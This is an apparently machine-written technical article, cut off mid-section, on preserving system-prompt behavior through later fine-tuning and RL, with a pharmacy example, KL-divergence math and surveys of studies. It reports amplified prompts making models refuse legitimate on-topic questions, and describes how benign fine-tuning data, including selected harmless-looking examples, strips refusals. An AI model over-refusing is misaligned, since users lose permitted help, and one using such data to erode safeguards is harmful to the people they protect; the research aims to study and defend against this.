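# Keeping the behavior a system prompt produces intact through later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

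## System prompts, later training and three meanings of "intact"

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of a conversation with a language model to set the model's role, rules or tone. A few sentences can keep a chatbot to one subject, make it decline certain requests or have it answer in the voice of a pirate. Many developers also train the model further on new examples or tasks, which changes it more lastingly, and the same prompt may then work less well than it did on the original model. Before asking how to prevent this, a developer has to decide what should stay intact, because people use "intact" to mean at least three things.

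### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model turns text into probabilities. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training chat models, sets out. For an input x and a response y made of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on:

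P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

Software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier answers into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers between the turns, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes. This sequence is the input x, and the model continues it from the marker that opens its own turn. Adding a system prompt therefore changes only x, not the weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the model converts inputs into probabilities.

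Training changes a model's weights, and the model uses the same weights for every input. An update meant for one kind of conversation can therefore shift the output probabilities in all the others, including conversations that begin with a system prompt that never appeared in the training data.

Prompted behavior is how a model responds when a given system prompt is present. Default behavior is how the same model responds to the same messages without it, and the prompt effect is the difference between the two. Both conditions occur in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation page, its Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, but updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, which developers use to call the model from their own software. The prompt effect can be large. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended habits that models pick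 up from their training data, found that adding Anthropic's published prompts made these habits much less frequent in Claude but did not eliminate them.

System prompts are also supposed to outrank what users write. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, so the model should refuse. OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the Chain of Command, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* places it at the core of the company's rules for model behavior. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn the ranking through the same kinds of training that developers later use for other purposes. No program enforces it, so later training can weaken it too.

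### A pharmacy's assistant, step by step

Suppose an online pharmacy wants an assistant for its customers. It downloads an open-weight chat model, one whose weights the maker has published. This is a common route. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported growing demand for such models from companies that want cheaper AI they can customize, while OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* announces that OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning platform. In the system prompt, the pharmacy tells the model to help with orders and adds a safety rule: never recommend a dose, and refer every question about doses to a pharmacist. It tests the model with this prompt and is satisfied.

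The model's answers are still too long and get the return policy wrong, so the pharmacy collects 10,000 good replies from its human staff and trains the model on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each example, SFT adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model gives to the staff member's reply. In symbols, it minimizes the average of −log P(y | x) over the examples. The loss normally covers only the tokens of the reply, so a system prompt in the training data serves as context, and the model does not learn to write it. If the pharmacy leaves its prompt out of the 10,000 examples, the training includes no test of how the model behaves when the prompt is present.

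To save memory, the pharmacy uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers there are to learn. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 8 its B and A have 65,536 in total. *LoRA* (2021), which proposed the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA still matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

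Last, the pharmacy wants the assistant to process refunds by operating the order system. Good examples are hard to write but success is easy to check, so the company uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts each refund several times. A grader gives a reward of 1 if the right sum reached the right customer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The objective resembles that of SFT, with two changes. The current model generates the responses, which makes the method on-policy, and each response is weighted by its advantage, which measures how its reward compares with those of other attempts at the same task. The pharmacy's reward covers only refunds, so an attempt that issues the correct refund and also recommends a dose gets the same reward as one that issues the refund and keeps to the rule.

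Later training here means any training after the prompt's first successful test. Its best-known side effect is forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability or behavior. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained chat models on 9,600 short factual questions and answers. Before this training, one of the models correctly wrote a letter to a friend in all lowercase letters when asked. Afterward, it answered the same request with a single sentence that broke the lowercase rule. The paper's hypothesis is that short training answers make the model's replies terse in general, and that instruction following suffers more than stored knowledge. Safety behavior can also weaken. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on Alpaca, a harmless general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of seven chat models, though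 training on narrower task data mostly did not.

Freezing the original weights does not prevent such losses, because the model computes its answers from W and the correction together. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model did worse after standard LoRA fine-tuning than a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

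The choice between SFT and RL seems to matter more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same small chat model with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use, in dozens of runs with different settings. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on those benchmarks. The researchers propose that this is because RL can only reinforce responses the model already produces with some frequency, whereas SFT pulls the model toward whatever the examples contain, even if it would rarely produce such responses itself.

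### Measuring how far a model has moved

To compare a model before and after training, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum is over all possible responses y. The result is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it.

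Take one input, the pharmacy's prompt followed by a customer's question about a dose, and sort the responses into two kinds. The original model refers the customer to a pharmacist with probability 0.99 and names a dose with probability 0.01. After later training, both probabilities are 0.50. With natural logarithms:

- Original model first: 0.99 × log(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.50) ≈ 0.64
- Trained model first: 0.50 × log(0.50/0.99) + 0.50 × log(0.50/0.01) ≈ 1.61

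In *Regularization*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert calls the divergence forward when the target distribution comes first and reverse when the model in training comes first. With the original model as the target, the forward divergence here is 0.64 and the reverse is 1.61. The reverse figure is higher because half of the trained model's responses are of a kind the original almost never gave. If training had gone from 50/50 to 99/1 instead, the two figures would be swapped. Forward KL rises most when the trained model drops what the original often did, and reverse KL when it takes up what the original seldom did.

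A KL penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows as the model's output distribution diverges from that of a frozen copy, called the reference model. RL usually uses the reverse KL divergence.

Each of these figures is for a single input, and a reported KL divergence is an average over whichever inputs someone chose. If the pharmacy measures it on refund requests, it may find almost no change even though the answers to dose questions have changed completely. It is still unclear how well a measurement on the new task predicts changes elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting well, with a simple curve accounting for 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in language models. Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting.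 In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each comparison rested on six trained models. A small KL on the training task is therefore a hopeful sign that the behavior a safety prompt produces has survived, but it cannot replace a test with the prompt in place.

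### Three things a developer may want to keep

The pharmacy might ask whether the model still refers dose questions to a pharmacist when the prompt is present. This is compliance, and it concerns only prompted behavior. The pharmacy might instead ask whether the prompt still makes the same difference to the model's behavior. This difference is the prompt effect, and finding it takes two measurements, one with the prompt and one without. Or the pharmacy might want the model to keep referring customers to a pharmacist when the prompt is absent. This is persistence, and a behavior that has passed from the prompt into the weights in this way is called an internalized behavior.

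A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The figures below are invented. The pharmacy asks each model the same dose questions twice and counts how often the model names a dose.

| Model | Names a dose, with prompt | Names a dose, without prompt | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 60% | 59 points |
| Retrained model A | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Retrained model B | 40% | 99% | 59 points |

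Model A complies as well as the original did, and the behavior persists without the prompt, but the prompt effect is gone. Model B has the same prompt effect as the original, to the percentage point, but breaks the rule in two out of five answers. Later training made it more likely to name doses in general, so the prompt reduces the rate by as much as before but from a higher starting rate. The original model complies but shows no persistence, because it names a dose more often than not when the prompt is removed.

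Which result is acceptable depends on how the pharmacy uses the model. If every conversation begins with the prompt, compliance protects customers, so model A is acceptable. But the company may also want to run the same model without the safety rule, as a reference tool for its pharmacists, who need doses. Model A is useless to them unless some other prompt can restore the old behavior, and the table does not show whether one can. A firm that serves many clients from one set of weights has the same problem, because it sells the ability to switch behaviors on and off by prompt.

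Persistence matters most when the developer can't be sure the prompt will be used, for instance because others will download the weights and write their own. It also saves money by allowing shorter prompts. OpenAI lists shorter prompts, which cost less and get faster responses, among the reasons to fine-tune.

Under all three meanings, the starting behavior is imperfect. As Mu and colleagues increased the number of simple if-then rules in a system prompt to as many as 20, the pass rates of several models fell toward zero, even though no user message conflicted with the rules. The real prompts they collected contained 5.1 rules on average. Newer models do better, but unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system rule and a user's request. On average the models kept to the rule in 84.6% of cases, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3%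 and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%.

Changing only the prompt's wording can shift these figures substantially. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened the rules, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override them, average compliance on a matched set of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. A developer who rewrites the prompt and retrains the model together will not know which change affected the score.

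## The difference a prompt makes as a quantity to preserve

The invented figures for the pharmacy counted one behavior, naming a dose. A system prompt usually changes much else besides, such as the length of replies, their tone and the questions the model turns away, and a training objective needs a number for every response the model might give. Comparing the probabilities that one model assigns to the same response with and without the prompt supplies that number. For a system prompt s, an input x and a response y, define the prompt effect as

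D(x, y) = log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

D is positive for responses that the prompt makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. A value of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the prompt doubles the response's probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so D is a sum over tokens, and a developer can see which words the prompt makes more or less likely.

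### A prompt as an implicit reward

RL with a KL penalty looks for the distribution of responses, call it q, that earns the most reward without moving too far from a reference model. Take the unprompted model as the reference and b as the weight of the penalty. The quantity to maximize is

average reward under q − b × KL(q ‖ p(· | x))

Now let the reward be b × D(x, y). With both terms written as averages over responses drawn from q, this becomes

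b × average[log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)] − b × average[log q(y) − log p(y | x)]

The two log p(y | x) terms cancel, which leaves

−b × average[log q(y) − log p(y | s, x)] = −b × KL(q ‖ p(· | s, x))

This is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best q is the prompted model. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses the same argument to show that such an objective has only one best distribution. It also notes that multiplying the reward and the penalty weight by the same positive factor leaves that distribution unchanged, which is why b doesn't affect the result here.

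In the pharmacy's case, the original model named a dose 60% of the time without the prompt and 1% of the time with it. If all its other replies refer the customer to a pharmacist, D is log(0.99/0.40) ≈ 0.91 for a referral and log(0.01/0.60) ≈ −4.09 for a dose. An RL run that used these values as rewards, with a penalty weight of 1 and the unprompted model as the reference, would produce 99% referrals at its optimum.

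A system prompt can therefore be read as an implicit reward, but that reward may not match what the developer wanted, because the algebra works for any two distributions. If the pharmacy's prompt happens to make replies curt, D rewards curtness along with referrals. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) makes a similar point about token-level rewards: a model that has read extra text is not necessarily optimal for the task's true reward, so its log-ratio may not measure how much each token contributes to success.

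*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a different kind of added text, a worked example chosen for each question. The method has the model write responses without the example, then trains it to match the predictions it would make on those responses with the example. This amounts to RL with D as the reward, and it serves the real task only if the model with the example comes close to the best policy for that task. In a test of this condition on a tool-use dataset, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them with examples. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with examples, against 1.26 after ordinary SFT. These results are encouraging, but an example that contains a correct solution gives much more specific guidance than a paragraph of rules.

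Even a good demonstration can introduce unintended preferences among correct answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer twice as often as another. RL that rewards both equally keeps the two-to-one ratio at its optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that the optimum of self-distillation with a KL penalty keeps this ratio only if the demonstrations raise the probability of both answers by the same factor on average. Otherwise, the optimum can concentrate probability on fewer answers than the original model gave.

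Using D as a reward also serves a different aim from preserving D. At the optimum, the model behaves without the prompt as it previously did with the prompt. This is the goal of context distillation, and it can leave the prompt with little or no effect.

### Training on the difference

Two projects from 2024 trained models on close relatives of D. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, compared two opposite prompts. The positive one told the model that it follows strict ethical guidelines, and the negative one that it can generate any content regardless of ethics. Their method, DLMA, has the model answer each question once under each prompt, giving responses a1 and a2. It then scores the pair with the model's own probabilities:

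R = log[ p(a1 | positive) / p(a1 | negative) ] − log[ p(a2 | positive) / p(a2 | negative) ]

Each logarithm equals the effect of the positive prompt minus the effect of the negative one, and the default probability cancels out. The score is needed because sampling is random, so the answer written under the positive prompt is sometimes the worse of the two.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other, measured against a reference model. DLMA adds R to the DPO loss as a margin, so pairs with larger scores require a larger gap between the two responses. It also caps R so that extreme scores don't dominate.

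The researchers applied this to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare answers to questions from a safety dataset. The 7-billion-parameter DLMA model won 55% of comparisons with its starting model and lost 8%. Against a model trained by RL on human preference labels, it won 40% and lost 38%, so the two were about even. Removing the score R from the loss had a fairly small effect. The full method won 30% of comparisons with that version, lost 17%, and tied the rest. Generating both answers from the same prompt weakened the method more, and the full method won 53% and lost 24% against that version. Much of the benefit therefore came from using opposite prompts to write the training data, and less from measuring their effect precisely.

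DLMA drops its prompts after training, whereas *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* by Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) keeps them and tries to increase their effect. Its method, SAMI, starts from a set of constitutions, which are short lists of principles such as "be helpful" or "be harmless", along with their opposites. SAMI maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and responses, which measures how much a response reveals about the constitution that produced it. Mutual information is the average of log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x), where c is the constitution and p(y | x) is the average of p(y | c, x) over all constitutions. It is therefore an average prompt effect, measured against the average over prompted responses instead of the default.

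For each question, the model writes one response under each of several constitutions. The program then computes the probability of every response under every constitution, which gives a square table. The diagonal entries pair each response with the constitution it was written under, and training raises them relative to the rest of their row and column. Mistral 7B was trained this way for three rounds, with principles written by Claude Opus. With the constitution in both models' prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on 66% of helpfulness questions and 77% of harmlessness questions. In a separate summarization experiment with Llama 3 70B, win rates reached 68% for principles seen in training and 67% for new ones, so the training made the model better at following principles in general.

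SAMI also shows that maximizing the difference is risky. Its objective rewards responses that are easy to match to their constitutions, whether or not the responses are good. Fränken and colleagues warn that too much optimization produces gibberish, so they limited the number of updates in early rounds. A KL penalty toward the starting model did not help in their first tests. Preservation avoids part of this problem because the goal is only to keep the original difference, not to increase it. Neither project measured how much of the difference remained after training its models for another purpose.

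### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

A developer can also use the prompt effect without any training. Classifier-free guidance, which researchers adapted from image generators, computes the next token's probabilities twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

new score = log p(token without prompt) + γ × (log p(token with prompt) − log p(token without prompt))

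Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, and larger values push further in the same direction. In terms of the reward calculation, guidance resembles the optimum for a reward of γb × D. The two generally differ for γ above 1, because guidance rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once over whole responses.

Mu and colleagues added a filter that removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely token under the prompt. They tried guidance strengths up to 2 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At the best setting, the pass rate rose from 63.3% to 78.8% on a test that tries to distract the model from its system prompt by filling the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks. On precise formatting instructions, it rose from 66.6% to 77.2%. It barely changed on a benchmark where users try to make the model break its rules. Guidance added almost nothing after the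 researchers had trained the same model to follow system prompts, using SFT and then DPO, apparently because training had already produced most of the improvement. The score on the distraction test went from 81.3% to at most 83.9%, which is within the margin of error.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, continued this work with five open-weight models. They contrasted the developer's prompt with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant" and called the extra amplification, α (which corresponds to γ − 1), the system prompt strength. At α = 1, all five models followed formatting instructions more accurately, and Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, by 8.5 points. At α = 2, four of the five did worse than with no amplification.

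The test of topic limits shows the drawback more clearly. A system prompt restricted the model to one subject, such as medicine. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 18% of clearly off-topic questions without amplification, 61% at α = 1 and 81% at α = 2. Over the same range, its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73% and then to 44%. The paper describes acceptance as stable, but in its results table acceptance falls from α = 0 to α = 2 in every model. Amplification strengthens all of a prompt's effects, including a general tendency to refuse that the developer didn't ask for.

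### Three ways to preserve an effect

Suppose the developer trains the model further and wants to add a term to the objective that preserves the behavior the prompt produces. Let p0 be the original model and p1 the model in training, and let D0 and D1 be the prompt's effect in each. The added term could keep at least three different things fixed.

**To preserve the old prompted distribution**, the loss is a KL divergence between p0(· | s, x) and p1(· | s, x), averaged over inputs with the prompt in place. Persona-preserving regularization is a method of this type. This loss protects compliance directly, whatever happens to the default. But it also penalizes every improvement that later training would make under the prompt, including the shorter answers and correct return policy the pharmacy wanted from its customer assistant.

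**The old difference.** Here the loss asks the prompt to change the new default in the way it changed the old one. Exact equality between D1 and D0 is usually impossible once the default has moved, because the probabilities of all responses must still add up to 1. What the loss can demand is that D1 and D0 differ by the same constant for all responses to a given input. The target is then

p1(y | s, x) = p1(y | x) × exp(D0(x, y)) / Z(x)

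where Z(x) rescales the total to 1. If later training makes all answers shorter, the prompted answers may become shorter too. The developer must hold the default side of this equation fixed when computing the update. Otherwise the optimizer can restore the difference by making the default less safe, which is easier than making the prompted model safer. The method also needs four probabilities for each response, two from each model, and logarithms of very small probabilities make D0 unreliable for responses the original model almost never gave.

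A developer can preserve a behavioral score, such as the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests, by penalizing the model if its score with the prompt falls below the old level. The model is then free to change in every other respect, including behavior the developer wanted to keep but the score doesn't measure. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tests a rate-based method for consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the question contains a hint like "I believe the answer is B". The method, rate-matching, uses RL to make the model choose the hinted letter equally often with and without the hint. Gemma-2-2B learned to resist the hints, but it also came to answer D on 54% of questions without any hint, and a model that favors D looks resistant to hints for A, B and C. Rate-matching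 also takes 256 samples per question.

No published experiment seems to hold the old difference fixed while a model goes through later training. The closest work is Direct-OPD, a method from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It computes the log-ratio between versions of a small model before and after RL on mathematics, then uses that log-ratio as a reward for a second, often stronger model, with a KL penalty toward the second model's starting point. The optimum is the second model's starting distribution multiplied by a power of the small model's ratio. When the power is 1, this has the same form as the target above, with RL in place of the prompt and another model in place of the retrained one.

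The experiment distinguishes copying a distribution from copying a difference. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, while the small model scored 51.3% after its RL. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the small one lowered its score to roughly 50%, but training it on the small model's log-ratio raised its score to 63.1%. So when the new model is better than the old one in some respects, it can be better to preserve the difference than the distribution.

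This supports the second loss only by analogy. Contest mathematics has clear right answers, and RL had changed the small model specifically to produce them. Feng and colleagues also had to adjust the penalty weight during training, because the size of the log-ratio depends on how the small model's RL was set up, which can't be determined from the two versions of the model. A developer preserving a prompt's effect in one model has an easier job here, because the original strength is 1.

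### A preserved difference with a weaker behavior

An example, again with invented figures, shows what the second loss would and would not protect. A model refuses 50% of harmful requests by default and 90% with its safety prompt. The odds of refusal are 1 to 1 without the prompt and 9 to 1 with it, so the prompt multiplies the odds by nine, which adds log 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds. If refusing and complying are the only two kinds of response, this increase equals D for refusing minus D for complying.

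Later training cuts the default refusal rate to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the prompt still multiplies the odds by nine, they become 9 to 4, and the model refuses 9 requests out of 13, about 69%. The target formula gives the same answer. The old probability ratios were 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for refusing and 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 for complying. Multiplying the new default probabilities by these ratios gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum, 0.52, gives 69% and 31%. With the prompt in place, the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, rises from 10% to 31%, even though the prompt still multiplies the odds of refusal by nine.

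The 69% figure also depends on every request having the same chance of refusal. If the new default refusal rate is instead 5% for half the requests and 35% for the other half, the average is still 20%, but a prompt that multiplies the odds of refusal by nine on each request raises that average to only about 58%. A developer who has only the average rates can't tell which case applies.

Classifier-free guidance could in principle make up the loss. Raising the log-odds from −1.39, the new default, to 2.20, the old prompted level, takes a guidance strength of (2.20 + 1.39)/2.20 ≈ 1.63. That is within the range Mu and colleagues tried, but it would have the side effects of amplification.

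In the reverse case, later training raises default refusal to 90% and leaves prompted refusal at 90%. The difference is now zero, yet the model is at least as likely as before to refuse each harmful request. Under a loss on the old difference, this counts as a complete failure, and training would push prompted refusal to odds of 81 to 1, almost 99%. Customers would notice if the extra caution spread to harmless requests.

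| What the loss holds in place | Prompted refusal if the default falls to 20% | Prompted refusal if the default rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompted distribution | 90% | 90% |
| Old difference | 69% | 99% |
| Score of at least 90% | 90% or more | 90% or more |

These values satisfy each loss on its own, but real training would balance that loss against the new task. The old difference alone is the wrong target for a safety rule that must hold whenever the prompt is present. It suits a developer who sells behavior that can be switched on and off, or who wants general improvements to reach the prompted model. It seems possible to combine the difference as a target with a minimum refusal rate, but this would need the same missing experiment.

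### Four measurements and a control

Telling these cases apart requires measuring behavior on the same requests with and without the prompt, both before and after later training. The table compares the original model with three possible results.

| | Without prompt | With prompt | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 50% | 90% | 40 | 2.20 |
| After, log-odds effect preserved | 20% | 69% | 49 | 2.20 |
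| After, effect in points preserved | 20% | 60% | 40 | 1.79 |
| After, default risen | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the prompt's effect grew by nine percentage points but stayed the same in log-odds, and the model became less safe under its prompt. The two measures differ because percentages are bounded at 0% and 100%, so a prompt can add at most ten points to a baseline of 90% but up to eighty to a baseline of 20%. Log-odds have no such limits. A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 in log-odds, while an equal rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.40 and removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Percentage points are better for estimating how many customers a change affects, while log-odds are better for measuring how strongly the prompt influences the model. However, log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, so near those ends a few responses can change the result substantially.

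The four cells also help locate a fault. If refusal fell in both conditions and the log-odds effect stayed the same, as in the second row, the model has become less cautious in general. If default refusal stayed the same but prompted refusal fell, the model has stopped attending to the prompt, and the repair should focus on training examples that contain it.

A test of a protection method also needs an unprotected model for comparison, because later training may change that model's behavior. In what they call a relapse test, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each consistency-trained model for 125 steps on harmless instruction data, and did the same to the original model, which had no consistency training. They then measured how often a wrong hint changed an answer the model otherwise got right.

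In Llama 3.1 8B, rate-matching cut the following of wrong hints from 55.5% to 4.2%, an improvement of 51.3 points. The harmless fine-tuning brought it back up to 19.2%, a rise of 15.0 points, so the model seems to have lost 29% of that improvement. However, the original model also became more susceptible, going from 55.5% to 69.9%, a rise of 14.4 points. Subtracting this drift reduces the loss to about 1% of the improvement. But in log-odds, the rate-matched model's increase was much larger than the original's, at 1.76 compared with 0.62.

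Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the protection. Subtracting percentage points assumes that fine-tuning raises the failure rate by the same amount whether a model starts at 4% or 56%. Subtracting log-odds assumes that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in both cases. The experiment cannot show which assumption is right, so the underlying rates matter more than either summary. On Gemma, the four consistency methods lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement before the subtraction, and none had a relapse distinguishable from zero after it. The drift-adjusted and log-odds analyses were exploratory, and the experiment tested hints in multiple-choice questions, not system prompts.

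A study of system prompts would need to measure the four cells twice, once for the protected model and once for a model that went through the same later training without protection. The second model is needed because subtracting the default cell removes general drift from one model's prompt effect but doesn't show how large that effect would have been without the protection.

### How much a safety score moves by itself

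Each of these subtractions combines the errors of the numbers that go into it, and safety scores of fine-tuned models are not very stable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this instability in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, for up to five passes through the data. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which govern chance elements of training such as the order of examples. A separate model judged how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled.

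Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness but made no clear difference to Mistral's. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so the "after" cells can be less reliable than the "before" cells.

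The four-cell measurement is especially sensitive to this noise. With 440 independent requests per cell and rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The change in the prompt effect combines four such rates, so its 95% margin is about plus or minus 9 points. Using the same requests in all cells should narrow the margin, but variation between seeds adds further uncertainty. A five-point drop in the prompt effect in a single run is therefore weak evidence that training reduced the effect.

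Software details can matter as much. Gupta and colleagues found that the answer read from a model's first token, a common shortcut, differed from the answer the model went on to write in up to a fifth of cases. They also compared LoRA corrections before and after merging them into the original weights at 16-bit precision, as developers often do before release. Merging changed the results of 48 of 51 models by more than a preset tolerance, and it weakened the protection from rate-matching on both base models. A developer who tests the unmerged model and releases the merged one has therefore tested a slightly different system from the one released.

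Fraser and colleagues also ran a control that helps interpret a drop in safety. They trained the Llama model on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, but with answers it had written itself in place of the supplied ones. This model was far less harmful than one trained on the supplied answers, which suggests that the harm came mostly from the new content rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. However, such a run is not always a neutral baseline, because training a model on its own answers can also change its behavior. When Gupta and colleagues trained models on their own hint-free answers mixed with general instruction data, the rate of following wrong hints fell from 49% to 24% in Gemma and rose from 56% to 59% in Llama.

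## What supervised fine-tuning does to a safety prompt

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a safety prompt adds to this default caution. Later training can weaken the default refusals, the extra caution from the prompt, or both. Most experiments measure only the default refusals. The few that also test a safety prompt suggest that its effect can survive training on harmless data fairly well, but mainly when the training examples leave the prompt out.

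### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through either the Alpaca or the Dolly instruction dataset. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the top score from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5. After training on Dolly, the shares were 12.1% in Llama and 23.9% in GPT-3.5.

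The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training on purely helpful answers might upset the balance between helpfulness and caution. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, from November 2026, examined the same problem in newer models and on a larger scale, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The main recipe was LoRA on 1,600 examples, repeated with three random seeds. A run counted as weakening refusal if fine-tuning raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points.

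Across the seven models in the main comparison, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly and 15 points for Code-Alpaca. Of the two narrower datasets, MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, never weakened refusal by this standard, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, did so only in OLMo-2-13B.

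The seed sometimes made a large difference. Qwen3-14B complied with 1.4% of harmful requests before training on Code-Alpaca and with 10%, 13% or 36% afterward, depending on the seed. Full fine-tuning increased compliance more than LoRA did. Across the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

The examples within a dataset also differ in how much harm they do. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) selected 100 harmless Alpaca examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on them raised its attack success rate from 0% to 71%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or math questions. The answers in the training data matter too. The Llama model that Fraser and colleagues trained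 on its own answers to Dolly's questions became safer after one pass.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several methods that train only a small number of parameters and found that safety could fall, hold or improve. LoRA tended to improve safety, while methods that learn an artificial prompt tended to reduce it. So we can't generalize the 21 out of 21 result for Alpaca to all LoRA fine-tuning.

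Knowing in advance which models are fragile would be useful. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed a fragility score from the internal activations of unmodified models, then trained some of them on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Among the models that were safe at the start, the one with the lowest score also had the lowest harmful compliance after training on 200 examples. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one model's rank in a small group.

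### Fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as the forgetting explanation predicts, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The 2026 study of 138 fine-tuned models tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a request is harmful. The researchers fitted the probes to each original model and then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

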